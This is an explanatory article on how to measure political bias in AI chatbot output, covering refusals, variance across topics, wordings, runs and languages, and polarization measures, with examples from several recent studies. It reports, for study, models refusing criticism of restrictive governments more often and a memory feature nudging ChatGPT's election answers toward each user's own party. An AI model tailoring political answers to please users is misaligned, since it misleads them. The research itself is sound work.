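Weak models can look neutral because they answer at random. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) gave political orientation quizzes to base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots. They scored close to the political center, although Rozado's three other methods, which analyzed text the models wrote, showed a slight lean to the left. Rozado suggests that the base models often answered the quizzes incoherently, and incoherent answers average out near the middle. Small chatbots can look neutral for the same reason.

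The Swedish study illustrates several of the other cases. Bruinsma and colleagues combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, press releases and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total. The researchers ran each prompt once, at temperature 0, so the study can't measure run-to-run variability. Some 146,350 outputs contained text.

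Chalmers University of Technology's press release of October 22, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), uses the labels neutral, positive and negative. The paper used five labels, which describe stance rather than tone: only in favor, mostly in favor, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, and only against. It treated refusal as a separate outcome. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is related to one of the tested models, assigned the labels, and the researchers had not finished checking them against human ones.

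Bruinsma and colleagues calculated the models' positions only from responses to the neutral prompts, about a third of the texts, because an average over all three versions of the prompts would be a poor measure of the models' defaults. The models argued against a proposal 97–99% of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea, and for it 83–93% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea. In an average, these texts would largely cancel out, whatever the model wrote without such an instruction.

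On the neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favor of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. This is more likely because some of the neutral prompts invited agreement than because all six models favored nearly everything on a list that includes both higher and lower taxes. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which asks for a case in favor.

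This bias toward agreement affects all six models, so comparing them is more informative than measuring their distance from zero. Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. On prison sentences for children, it scored +1.40, while the others averaged +0.63.

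A model's texts on a single issue can also include both support and opposition. Of Grok's 77 texts about a third legal gender, 12 were in favor, 25 were neutral, 37 were against and 3 were refusals. The average of −0.46 suggests mild opposition, but 20 of the texts presented only arguments against the proposal and 11 presented only arguments for it. The wording of the proposal was the same each time, so the differences came from the writing task or from chance.

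According to the press release, the models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics. That claim rests on the models' distances from the eight parties in parliament. The voting guides placed each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue, with no neutral option. On each issue, a model that scored exactly 0 would be 1 point from every party that answered mildly and 2 points from every party that answered strongly, whichever side the party took. A model that scored 0 on every issue would therefore be closest to the party with the most mild answers, which need not be centrist.

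The Social Democrats were the closest party to each of the six models, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no model's distances to any two parties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The data support the conclusion that no model clearly favors a party. They don't show that the models hold centrist positions, because neutral text is not the same as centrist policy.

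### What to do with refusals

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are positive, 10 are negative and 50 are refusals. If refusals count as zero, the average is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30. If the researcher drops them, 80% of the remaining 50 answers are positive and 20% are negative, so the average is 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60.

The standard deviation changes too. With three labels, the variance is the share of positive answers plus the share of negative answers, minus the square of the average. Counting refusals as zero gives a variance of 0.50 − 0.09 = 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.64. Dropping them raises the variance to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and the standard deviation to 0.80.

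Counting refusals as zero multiplies the average score of the texts a model writes by the share of prompts it answers. A model that refuses more often therefore looks more neutral, even if its texts are just as one-sided. Dropping refusals has the opposite weakness, because the average for a model that answers only 5 prompts out of 100 describes only those 5. The average of +0.30 describes what a user gets per request, while +0.60 describes the texts that the model writes. A paper can report both averages, along with the refusal rate.

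Counting refusals as zero instead of leaving them out makes little difference when they are rare. In the Swedish study, they made up 0.9% of the outputs. Bruinsma and colleagues left them out of the position scores, and counting them as zero would have moved Grok's score on a third legal gender only from −0.46 to −0.44. Technical failures were more common for DeepSeek. It returned 1,720 blank outputs, nearly all of which had reached the length limit, and the researchers treated them as missing. Counting them as neutral would have pulled DeepSeek's scores about 7% closer to zero for a purely technical reason.

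Refusals were far more common in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested 10 models on political leaders and institutions in 10 places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They sent each model seven kinds of request about each target, five times each, and obtained 13,524 responses.

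Two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for criticism. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The Board did not score the tone of the texts, but if every flyer and limerick had a sentiment of −0.8, counting refusals as zero would give averages of −0.69 for the permissive places and −0.53 for the restrictive ones. The models would then seem more favorable to restrictive governments. If refusals were dropped, both averages would be −0.8. Neither method would show that the models refused to write criticism more than twice as often for the restrictive places.

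Researchers also define refusal differently. For the three requests that called for a yes-or-no opinion, the Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides equal space without choosing one. The Swedish study treated a balanced text as neutral and scored it 0. Balanced answers of this kind are therefore missing from the Board's results but pull the Swedish study's average toward zero.

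### Should a model be equally positive about everyone?

A researcher can also compare average sentiment toward different people. Rozado asked 20 chatbots for commentary on 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of other Western countries. Each model answered 15 prompts per figure, drawn at random from a list of neutral templates, such as a request for the most important facts about the person. This produced about 87,000 texts. GPT-4o-mini labeled the sentiment toward the figure in each text as −1, 0 or +1, and Rozado averaged the labels by the figure's political side. Because every figure had the same number of prompts, averaging over answers gives the same result as averaging over people.

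The chatbots tended to write more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right, and their sentiment toward figures on the right seemed more variable. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. The results also depend on a single judge from the same developer as some of those chatbots.

The Oversight Board's opinion requests provide a more recent comparison, although they measure favorable answers rather than sentiment. The researchers asked whether each leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The models refused 41% of these requests for both groups of places. When they answered, they more often recommended supporting the authorities in permissive places. But they more often said there were no good reasons to protest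 against the authorities in restrictive places, which the Board coded as favorable to those authorities. Answers to the job-performance question did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Averaging the three questions would therefore partly cancel two significant differences in opposite directions. It would also treat the answers about protest as praise, which many were not. Of 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations, compared with 12% of 145 such responses for permissive places. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it gave an answer, but warning about arrest is different from approving of the government.

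A model's scores for different authorities can be equal without being neutral. Grok 4 Fast gave favorable answers about authorities in Chile 2% of the time, in China 2% and in the US 3%. If favorable answers count as +1 and unfavorable ones as −1, its average is about −0.95 in all three cases, which is far from neutral. Taiwan was an exception, with 49% favorable answers. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's responses about China were favorable, compared with 47% of its responses about Japan. Models that seldom refused supplied more of the opinions, so an average pooled over all ten models mostly describes those few.

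Older studies give mixed evidence on whether models favor their own country's leaders. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found strong agreement among models about which world leaders to score positively or negatively, and no significant home-country effect. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated leaders from China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union more favorably, with some exceptions. Both the model and the prompt language differed in that comparison, so either could have caused the difference.

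A difference in average sentiment may be a fault, or it may reflect what the people did. Rozado argues that AI systems should avoid taking sides on most lawful value questions that divide the public. On this view, large groups of mainstream politicians from each side should receive similar sentiment, because individual scandals and achievements should roughly average out over 290 people. A developer who accepts a persistent gap is in effect deciding that one side deserves more favorable treatment.

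The opposing answer is that differences between individual politicians average out only if the two groups behaved equally well, which their supporters dispute. An accurate text about a politician with a criminal conviction will contain more negative facts than one about a politician without a conviction. To make the averages equal, a model might have to leave out true criticism of one person or search for faults in another. Adding one disgraced president to the list can also move a group's average.

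This objection is hard to dismiss for open-ended questions about real people, since few people would want a chatbot to write equally warm biographies of Adolf Hitler and John F. Kennedy. But it doesn't apply when the facts are the same. In the name-swapping experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues, models gave Hitler an average score of −0.81 and Kennedy +0.13, even though the sentences were identical except for the name.

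In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to texts that models write. They wrote two versions of an invented violation of international law, swapping the aggressor and the target and keeping every other detail the same. Seven models classified the violation, rated its severity, and argued for each side. A judge compared each pair of responses on five aspects, such as loaded wording and the assignment of responsibility, and gave the pair a total from 0 (no inconsistency) to 15.

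Two long responses always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues used pairs of fictional countries and pairs without recent conflicts as a baseline instead of expecting a score of zero. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension than about the baseline pairs, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The researchers counted it as unequal treatment when a model refused to answer, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. These cases accounted for much of the disparity in some models, so the researchers also report scores without such pairs.

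Equal treatment is a convincing standard for this experiment because the conduct is identical by design. Rozado's comparison can't separate how the models treat people from what those people did, so political bias in the models is only one possible explanation for the gap in its results.

### Measuring change from a source text

When a model summarizes or rewrites a text, researchers can compare the result with the original instead of with zero:

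change = score of the summary − score of the source

Comparing a summary's score with its source's score cancels out any constant offset in the scorer, as comparisons between models do. The source also provides a baseline for how negative the facts are, so a summary of an article about a massacre doesn't look biased just because it is grim.

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets (five left, five center and five right) and had every browser summarize every article. GPT-5.2 rated each article and summary from −1 to +1 on its political slant and on its stance toward each of the two main parties.

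The articles were not neutral on average. Their stance toward Republicans was positive in 835 articles and negative in 4,203, for an average of −0.24. Their stance toward Democrats was positive in 752 and negative in 2,136, for an average of −0.10. A browser that preserved every article's stance would have the same averages, so it would look biased against Republicans if bias were measured as distance from zero, even though all of that negativity came from the articles.

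The browsers mostly reduced slant. On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received more neutral summaries, while 94.7% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. Scoring errors could explain some of this reduction. The judge's slant labels were right 80% of the time when checked against human labels, and an article wrongly labeled as slanted will often have a summary correctly labeled as neutral. But such errors should also make neutral articles appear to gain a slant about as often. The percentages correspond to roughly 1,650 slanted articles with more neutral summaries and 440 neutral articles with slanted ones, so errors alone probably don't explain the reduction.

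Change scores can still be hard to interpret. The browsers toned down a larger share of pro-Republican articles (41.2%) than of anti-Republican ones (22.6%), but because there were five times as many anti-Republican articles, they toned down more of those (about 950, compared with about 340). If all of these became fully neutral, and if we ignore the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side, the average stance toward Republicans rose from −0.24 to about −0.20. The summaries as a whole were then slightly less hostile toward Republicans than the articles, even though any one pro-Republican article was more likely to be toned down. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference in rates may come from how the articles express their stances rather than from bias in the browsers.

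A change of zero means that the summary kept the source's score, whatever that score was. A browser that copied a propaganda leaflet word for word would have a change of zero. The method also needs a source text, so it doesn't work when a user just asks a chatbot whether taxes should rise.

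## Variability across topics, wordings, repeated runs, languages and users

A model's answers can vary a little or a lot around the same average score, for at least five reasons. The topic, the wording of the prompt or its language may change. The model may also answer the same prompt differently when the researcher sends it again. A chatbot with access to a user's earlier conversations may answer two people differently. A standard deviation of 0.4 means something different in each case, so a paper that reports a standard deviation should specify what varied.

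| What varies | What stays the same | What a large spread suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The type of prompt | The subjects differ, or the model favors some of them |
| Wording | The topic | The answer depends on how a user phrases the question |
| Run | The whole prompt | The model has no settled answer |
| Language | The topic and meaning | Speakers of different languages get different answers, or the translation or scorer is at fault |
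| User | The question | The chatbot adapts its answer to the person |

Sentiment scores can reasonably differ across topics, since an accurate answer about famine contains more negative words than one about public libraries. Differences across repeated runs or rewordings of the same question are harder to justify, because only chance or phrasing has changed.

### Splitting the variance between topics and runs

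Suppose a researcher asks a model twice about each of two topics. The answers on the first topic score +0.8 and +0.4, and those on the second score −0.4 and −0.8. The topic means are +0.6 and −0.6, the overall mean is 0, and the run-to-run standard deviation within each topic is 0.2.

The distance of any score from the overall mean has two parts:

score − overall mean = (topic mean − overall mean) + (score − topic mean)

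Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within one topic, the first part is constant and the second part averages zero, so the products cancel when the researcher averages over that topic's answers. Only the squares remain:

total variance = variance of the topic means + average variance within topics

In the example, both topic means lie 0.6 from the overall mean, so the variance between topics is 0.6² = 0.36. The variance within topics is 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.40, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63, and differences between topics account for 90% of it. (If some topics have more answers than others, each topic counts in proportion to its answers.)

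Suppose a second model has topic means of +0.2 and −0.2 and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.6. Its total variance is 0.04 + 0.36, which is also 0.40. The two models have the same average and standard deviation, but the second is much less consistent within a topic. If the scores within each topic follow a bell curve, about 37% of the second model's answers on its more positive topic are negative, compared with about 0.1% of the first model's.

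A researcher needs at least two runs per prompt to tell these models apart. Even then, run-to-run noise in the topic means inflates the observed variance between topics, on average by the variance within topics divided by the number of runs. With two runs, that adds 0.02 for the first model and 0.18 for the second, so the second model's topics would look much further apart than they are. Subtracting this amount from the observed variance between topics corrects the estimate.

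The same method works for more sources of variability. A researcher who writes several wordings for each topic and runs each wording several times can split the total variance into variance between topics, between wordings of the same topic, and between runs of the same wording.

### What a single run at temperature zero leaves out

At temperature zero, the variance between runs drops to about zero, however large it would be in normal use. If each model's single answer on a topic happened to match that topic's average score, a researcher would report a standard deviation of 0.6 for the first model, close to the true 0.63, and 0.2 for the second.

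Temperature zero can also make the wording of a prompt look more important than it is. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, examined this with eight open-weight (downloadable) models, four from the Gemma 3 family and four from Qwen 3. The models took the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, in 14 languages. It scores respondents from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Both axes measure political lean, but the variance splits in the same way for sentiment.

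The researchers drew 300 combinations of language, introduction, instructions, option order and answer format for each model. They did not sample answers. For every statement, they read the probability that the model gave to each of the four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These probabilities determine how much the answers to a fixed prompt would vary, so the researchers could calculate the run-to-run variance without repeating anything. The total then splits into two components:

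total variance = average variance at a fixed prompt + variance across prompts

Scores on the economic axis varied more when the prompt was fixed, while the social axis had more unexplained variance across prompts. Total variance was similar on the two axes. The questionnaire causes some of this difference, because the economic score depends on 18 heavily weighted statements and the social score on 43 with smaller weights. Purely random answers would give a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. Language had one of the largest effects across prompts, while storing the model's weights at lower precision had little effect in the larger models.

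The study then recalculated both components at temperatures from 0 to 2. For the four largest models, the total variance hardly changed. Lowering the temperature reduced the variance at a fixed prompt but increased the variance across prompts.

Sampling temperature can change how much of the variance in a model's answers comes from wording. Suppose a model must answer +1 (agree) or −1 (disagree), and when its answers are sampled, it agrees 55% of the time with one wording and 45% with another. The average scores are +0.1 and −0.1, and the total variance is 1.00, of which wording accounts for 0.01 and chance for 0.99. At temperature zero, the model always agrees with the first wording and always disagrees with the second. The total variance is still 1.00, but wording accounts for all of it. Testing one wording at temperature zero would show a perfectly stable answer, and testing both would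 show a complete reversal, but neither test would reveal that the model is almost equally likely to agree or disagree when its answers are sampled.

This shift was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models. The Gemma models already gave most of their probability to one option, so lowering the temperature had little effect on them.

A smaller spread also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the same position. When the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the standard deviation across prompts typically fell to 56% of its former value on the social axis and 85% on the economic axis. But the average economic score moved 0.33 points to the left. The runs with and without reasoning used different temperatures and length limits, so the reasoning may not be the only cause.

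### Small models that only look neutral

The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, scored close to zero on both axes, even though its most likely answer to 79% of the economic statements was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Its strong answers canceled out because only half of its answers pointed left, the share expected from a model that ignores the content of the statements.

The design of the experiment supports this explanation. If "strongly disagree" always came first, a model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis, which is strongly authoritarian. The researchers therefore reversed the order of the options in half of the prompts and varied the answer symbols separately, so that preferences for a position or symbol would average out to zero. Any remaining score should reflect the content of the statements, and the smallest model scored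 close to zero. *Navigating the digital spectrum* concludes that this model failed to engage with the statements and that its score is not evidence of centrism.

Answers agreed with one another more in the larger models. The share of economic answers pointing left rose to 71% for the largest Gemma model and 67% for the largest Qwen model. When instructed to answer as a centrist, the largest Gemma model gave strong answers to 21% of the economic statements instead of 61%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left. The smallest model gave strong answers with no consistent direction. The average position alone may not distinguish these two patterns, so papers should also report how strong the individual answers are and how often they point the same way.

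### Standard deviation and entropy

Some studies assign labels such as "positive" and "negative" and measure variability with entropy, which describes how evenly the answers are distributed across the labels. If p is the share of answers with a given label, then:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the labels, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when every answer has the same label and highest when all labels are equally common.

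| Answers | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0 | 0 |
| Half positive, half neutral | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half positive, half negative | 1 | 1 |
| A third each positive, neutral and negative | 1.58 | 0.82 |

Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between labels. A model that alternates between praise and neutral description has the same entropy as one that alternates between praise and condemnation, although the second is far less consistent. Entropy and standard deviation rank the last two rows of the table in opposite orders. Standard deviation is therefore the better choice for sentiment scores. Entropy is useful when labels have no natural order. For example, "refused" can be a label of its own, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether a refusal counts as zero. On a finer scale, neither measure shows whether the scores form opposed groups.

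Elbouanani and colleagues used entropy in their experiment with politicians' names. For each of the 450 sentences, they calculated the entropy of the labels that a model assigned as the name changed. Their inconsistency score is the average over all sentences:

inconsistency = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₄₅₀) / 450

Here H₁ is the entropy for the first sentence, and so on. A model scores zero if it gives each sentence the same label regardless of the name. If a sentence gets "neutral" with 90% of the names and "negative" with 10%, its entropy is 0.47 bits. All the models ran at temperature zero, so almost all the differences came from the names rather than from random sampling. But, as in the example of the two wordings, a name that has only a tiny effect can change the label when two labels are almost equally likely.

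Inconsistency was above zero in all 42 combinations of seven models and six languages, each with 593,550 predictions. Using invented names lowered it but did not remove it. Five of the ten invented names with the lowest average sentiment had the first name Vladimir or Boris, although the lowest average was only −0.06.

An inconsistency score doesn't show which politicians get more favorable labels. If 10% of the names get a negative label, the entropy is 0.47 bits whether those names are a random selection or all belong to far-right politicians. The researchers therefore also averaged the sentiment by political alignment and found more favorable scores for left and centrist politicians. Politicians with similar politics also got similar labels, sentence by sentence, so the effect of the names was not just noise. For example, the similarity between Joe Biden and Kamala Harris was 0.90, where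 1 means identical.

The bias was weaker in Arabic, Chinese and Russian for some models more than others. In Arabic, the larger Llama model showed a significant penalty for far-right politicians, but the smaller one did not. Aya-Expanse-32B, built for multilingual use, had a clearer bias in Arabic, Chinese and Russian than the other models. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that its training on translated text carried the bias over from English. For GPT-4o-mini, the published significance tests for English and Chinese are identical to four decimal places, presumably because of a copying error, so the result for at least one of the two languages is uncertain.

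The larger Qwen model had a stronger political bias than the smaller one, and its labels were also more similar across languages. Low variability is not evidence of neutrality, because a model can be consistent by having the same bias everywhere.

### How much wording matters

A change to a prompt can preserve its content or add to it. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on nine models, asking about 24 issues that included the war in Ukraine, China's treatment of minorities and several territorial disputes. They started with a direct question and then tried four other techniques: adding an argument against the model's first answer, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and asking in a local language. They used three paraphrases for each technique and took the majority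 answer as the model's stance.

The table shows how often the stance differed from the answer to the direct question. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. Two models could not answer the translated prompts, and only 18 issues had a relevant local language.

| Technique | Changed stances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing argument | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
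| Reversed question | 27 of 216 | 13% |
| Local language | 30 of 126 | 24% |

No technique changed the model's stance in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 of the 24 issues, and Mistral-7B did so on 19. No model changed its stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified.

Paraphrases test a model's stability better than opposing arguments do because they add no content to the prompt. Every model reversed its stance at least once among the three paraphrases of the direct questions, and Mistral-7B did so on 11 issues. GPT-5 stopped describing democracy as the main driver of the Arab Spring when the prompt included a short counterargument, but that doesn't necessarily indicate instability, since a reasonable person might also answer differently after hearing one.

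But the experiment can't show whether the paraphrasing caused those reversals. The models ran at a temperature of 0.9 and answered each prompt only once, so some of the differences come from chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time, whatever the wording. The majority of three answers will be "yes" 78% of the time, and two such majorities will disagree 34% of the time, which would be recorded as a change of stance. Models that answer more consistently would show fewer of these false changes, but without repeated runs nobody can say how many of the recorded changes were caused by the wording.

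In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 89 statements. They combined three versions of each statement (the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite) with ten ways of introducing it, then sent each of the 30 resulting prompts to each model three times, for a total of 88,110 answers. A researcher can compare the three answers to one prompt to estimate run-to-run variability, then check whether answers to different prompts vary more.

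Changing only the instruction that introduced a statement could move a model from one political side to the other. The base version of Llama-2-7B leaned moderately left when the instruction was "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it was "Please respond to the provided statement". The chat versions of the models were more stable, except for GPT-3.5. All of these models are now old. The reversal may also partly come from having few usable answers, because the researchers discarded about a third of all answers, including many from the base models, when their stance classifier was less than 90% confident.

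### When different methods disagree

The format of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Whose Side Are You On?*, from November 2026, collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models for their stance toward each post in seven ways. Five were multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model agreed with the post or supported it. One of the other two asked for a reply to the politician, and the other for a comment to share with the post. A second model labeled the stance of these texts. All the tested models ran at temperature zero.

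The researchers examined one model, Gemma-3-12B, in detail on 2,000 posts. For 1,460 posts (73%), at least four of its five multiple-choice answers agreed. Among those posts, the multiple-choice stance matched the written reply 60% of the time and the comment 55% of the time. All three methods gave the same stance for 714 posts, or 36% of the original 2,000. The paper also reports 76% agreement between multiple choice and comment, but that contradicts the 55%, so the figure presumably describes the reply and the comment.

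The researchers argue that this kind of disagreement does not necessarily mean the model's stance is unstable. Two of them examined 90 answers to 30 posts on which the methods disagreed. In 22, the model expressed its stance weakly or with reservations, so a guarded reply could count as neutral while the multiple-choice answer was a firm "support". In ten, it addressed a side issue instead of the main claim. In nine, it said the post gave too little information, and in five, all multiple-choice answers, it declined to take a side. The labeling model made only three errors. In a separate check, however, it mislabeled 4 of 35 replies and 7 of 35 comments, so its errors may explain more of the disagreement than those three cases suggest.

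The argument is sound for the model's underlying stance, but a politician who reads one reply sees only the stance expressed in that reply. In a measure of what people receive, a difference between formats is real variability, whatever its cause. It is best to report results for each format separately. The study instead excluded posts with inconsistent answers from its main results, so those results describe only cases in which a model was consistent.

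Whether a study counts neutral answers can also change its conclusion. When all answers to the multiple-choice questions were counted, agreement was 61% for the base version of Gemma-3-12B and 50% for the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version also gave more neutral answers (22%, compared with 3% for the base version). When neutral and unsure answers were left out, agreement was 68% for both versions. Most of the extra disagreement was therefore between taking a side and staying neutral, which adds less to a standard deviation than a switch from support to opposition.

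Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Agreement rose from 37% to 62% between the smallest and largest Llama models, but among Gemma models it peaked at 64% with the 4-billion-parameter model and fell to 50% with the 12-billion-parameter one. Consistency also does not always reflect political judgment. In the results for five countries, the model DictaLM never showed a consistent stance against a post from any political group. The researchers suspect a general tendency to agree, which would also make a model look consistent.

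### Differences between languages

Estimates of how much language matters vary widely. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10 (0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1). A model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that position than to right-wing authoritarianism in every language. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift the results about as much as French or German, so the size of the shift did not depend simply on how much text exists in a language. The researchers conclude that the models' political positions are much the same in all 14 languages, with some drift from translation and word choice.

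Alali and colleagues found much larger effects. Seven of their issues were disputes between countries with different languages, and in 36.7% of these cases the model's stance reversed between the two languages. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when the prompt was in Greek, but Türkiye when it was in Turkish. As before, chance could explain some of the reversals, and machine translation may have added others. But the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, which chance alone would not explain.

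The choice of topics probably explains most of the gap between the two studies. The Political Compass Test covers general values, on which Slovenian and French texts may not differ much. Greek and Turkish texts about the Aegean islands differ a lot, because their speakers are parties to the dispute. Language can therefore have a small effect on answers to a general questionnaire and still have a large effect on answers about a conflict between two countries.

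If a model's answers in each of two languages favor the readers' own country, these opposite positions cancel out in an overall average, as opposite positions on two topics do. A multilingual study should therefore report the average for each language.

### Separating personalization from chance

Most studies send their prompts through a developer interface, with no user history. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a person's earlier conversations, so its users may get different answers from those researchers measure. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested this in the four days before the November 2026 US midterm elections. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents preliminary results from 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races.

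Each participant installed a browser extension that used their own account to send questions about candidates, government policy, voting and local election news. It sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models from different companies rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without information about the memory setting.

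If the extension had sent each question only once per setting, any difference between the two answers could have come from memory or from chance. The second answer with memory off shows how much of the difference to expect from chance. The logic is easiest to see with squared differences. For one user and one question, let "shift" be the change that memory makes to the average answer. Then, on average:

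squared difference, memory on and off = shift² + variance with memory on + variance with memory off

squared difference, both off = 2 × variance with memory off

Suppose the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.5 both with and without memory, and memory shifts the answers by 0.3. The expected squared difference between an answer with memory and one without is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.59. For two answers from the same setting, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.09, and the square root of that is the shift of 0.3. A researcher with only one answer per setting would have only the 0.59 and could not tell that run-to-run variation accounts for 0.50 of it.

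The same reasoning applies to CITP, which reports average differences. On average, an answer with memory on and one with memory off differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers with memory off differed from each other. This effect is small, roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, but very unlikely to be due to chance.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that memory shifted the answers in any direction, because memory could also make them more random. In the example, a variance of 0.34 with memory on and no shift would also give 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.59. Comparing the two answers given with memory on can test this, because it shows how much answers vary when the setting stays the same. The audit's other main result also points to a real shift. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party, and extra randomness would not favor that party.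 The statistical evidence for this result is weaker than for the first.

When a model shifts its answers toward each user's own side, the shifts can cancel out in the overall average and appear only as a wider spread between users. The audit may also underestimate personalization, because the model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Any effect of that information is present in both settings, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

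A sentiment scorer would probably have missed the effect. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and memory did not substantially change the answers' tone or sources. The slant seemed to come from which facts the answers emphasized.

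## What polarization means beyond variability

Suppose a researcher scores ten answers from each of two models. Set A, from the first model, has five scores of +0.4 and five of −0.4. Set B, from the second, has eight zeros, one +0.894 and one −0.894. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. But most people would call set A polarized, because every answer takes a side, and set B mostly neutral with two outliers.

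Polarization in this sense means that scores divide into separate, opposed groups. Public opinion researchers measure it in several ways, some of which make less sense for one model than for a population.

### Definitions from research on public opinion

DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, used 20 years of national surveys to test the common belief that Americans were growing further apart. They found little guidance on what polarization meant, so they separated four properties. Dispersion is how far apart opinions are, which they measured with variance. Bimodality is how strongly people cluster in two camps with few in between. Constraint is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another, and consolidation is how closely opinions follow group membership, such as party. The surveys showed little evidence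 of growing polarization, except on abortion and between Republicans and Democrats.

Dispersion and bimodality can change separately. On a seven-point scale, two equal camps at 3 and 5 are as bimodal as two equal camps at 1 and 7, but much less dispersed. To measure bimodality, DiMaggio and colleagues used kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / standard deviation⁴

The fourth power gives outliers a lot of weight. Kurtosis is high when most scores lie near the mean and a few lie far away. It reaches its minimum of 1 when the scores split evenly between two values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Set A has a kurtosis of 1 and set B has a kurtosis of 5. (Many programs subtract 3, as DiMaggio and colleagues did, and would return −2 and +2.)

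DiMaggio and colleagues explain the need for constraint with a thought experiment in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses the side by flipping a coin. Opinion on each issue would be as dispersed and bimodal as possible, but people who agreed on one issue would often disagree on the next, so no large movement could form. The researchers would expect gridlock in such a society rather than civil strife.

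*Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) distinguished nine meanings of polarization. The table applies six of them to the two sets of scores, with distances measured on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Meaning | Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Highest score minus lowest | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Dispersion | Average distance from the mean | 0.40 | 0.18 |
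| Coverage | Number of different positions | 2 | 3 |
| Fragmentation | Number of separate groups | 2 | 3 |
| Group divergence | Average distance between group means | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Group consensus | Agreement within each group | Complete | Complete |

Set B is more polarized in four of these senses, set A is more polarized in one, and the two sets tie in the last. If a paper reports "polarization" without a formula, readers therefore cannot tell which kind of model would score higher. Studies of language models add more definitions, such as the polarization score in a study of headlines about Pakistan.

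### What changes when one model supplies all the scores

DiMaggio and colleagues cared about polarization because it makes compromise harder. People in separate camps can organize around demands that the other camp will never accept. Two clusters of scores mean something different when they come from ten chatbot answers rather than from people, because those clusters aren't groups that can organize.

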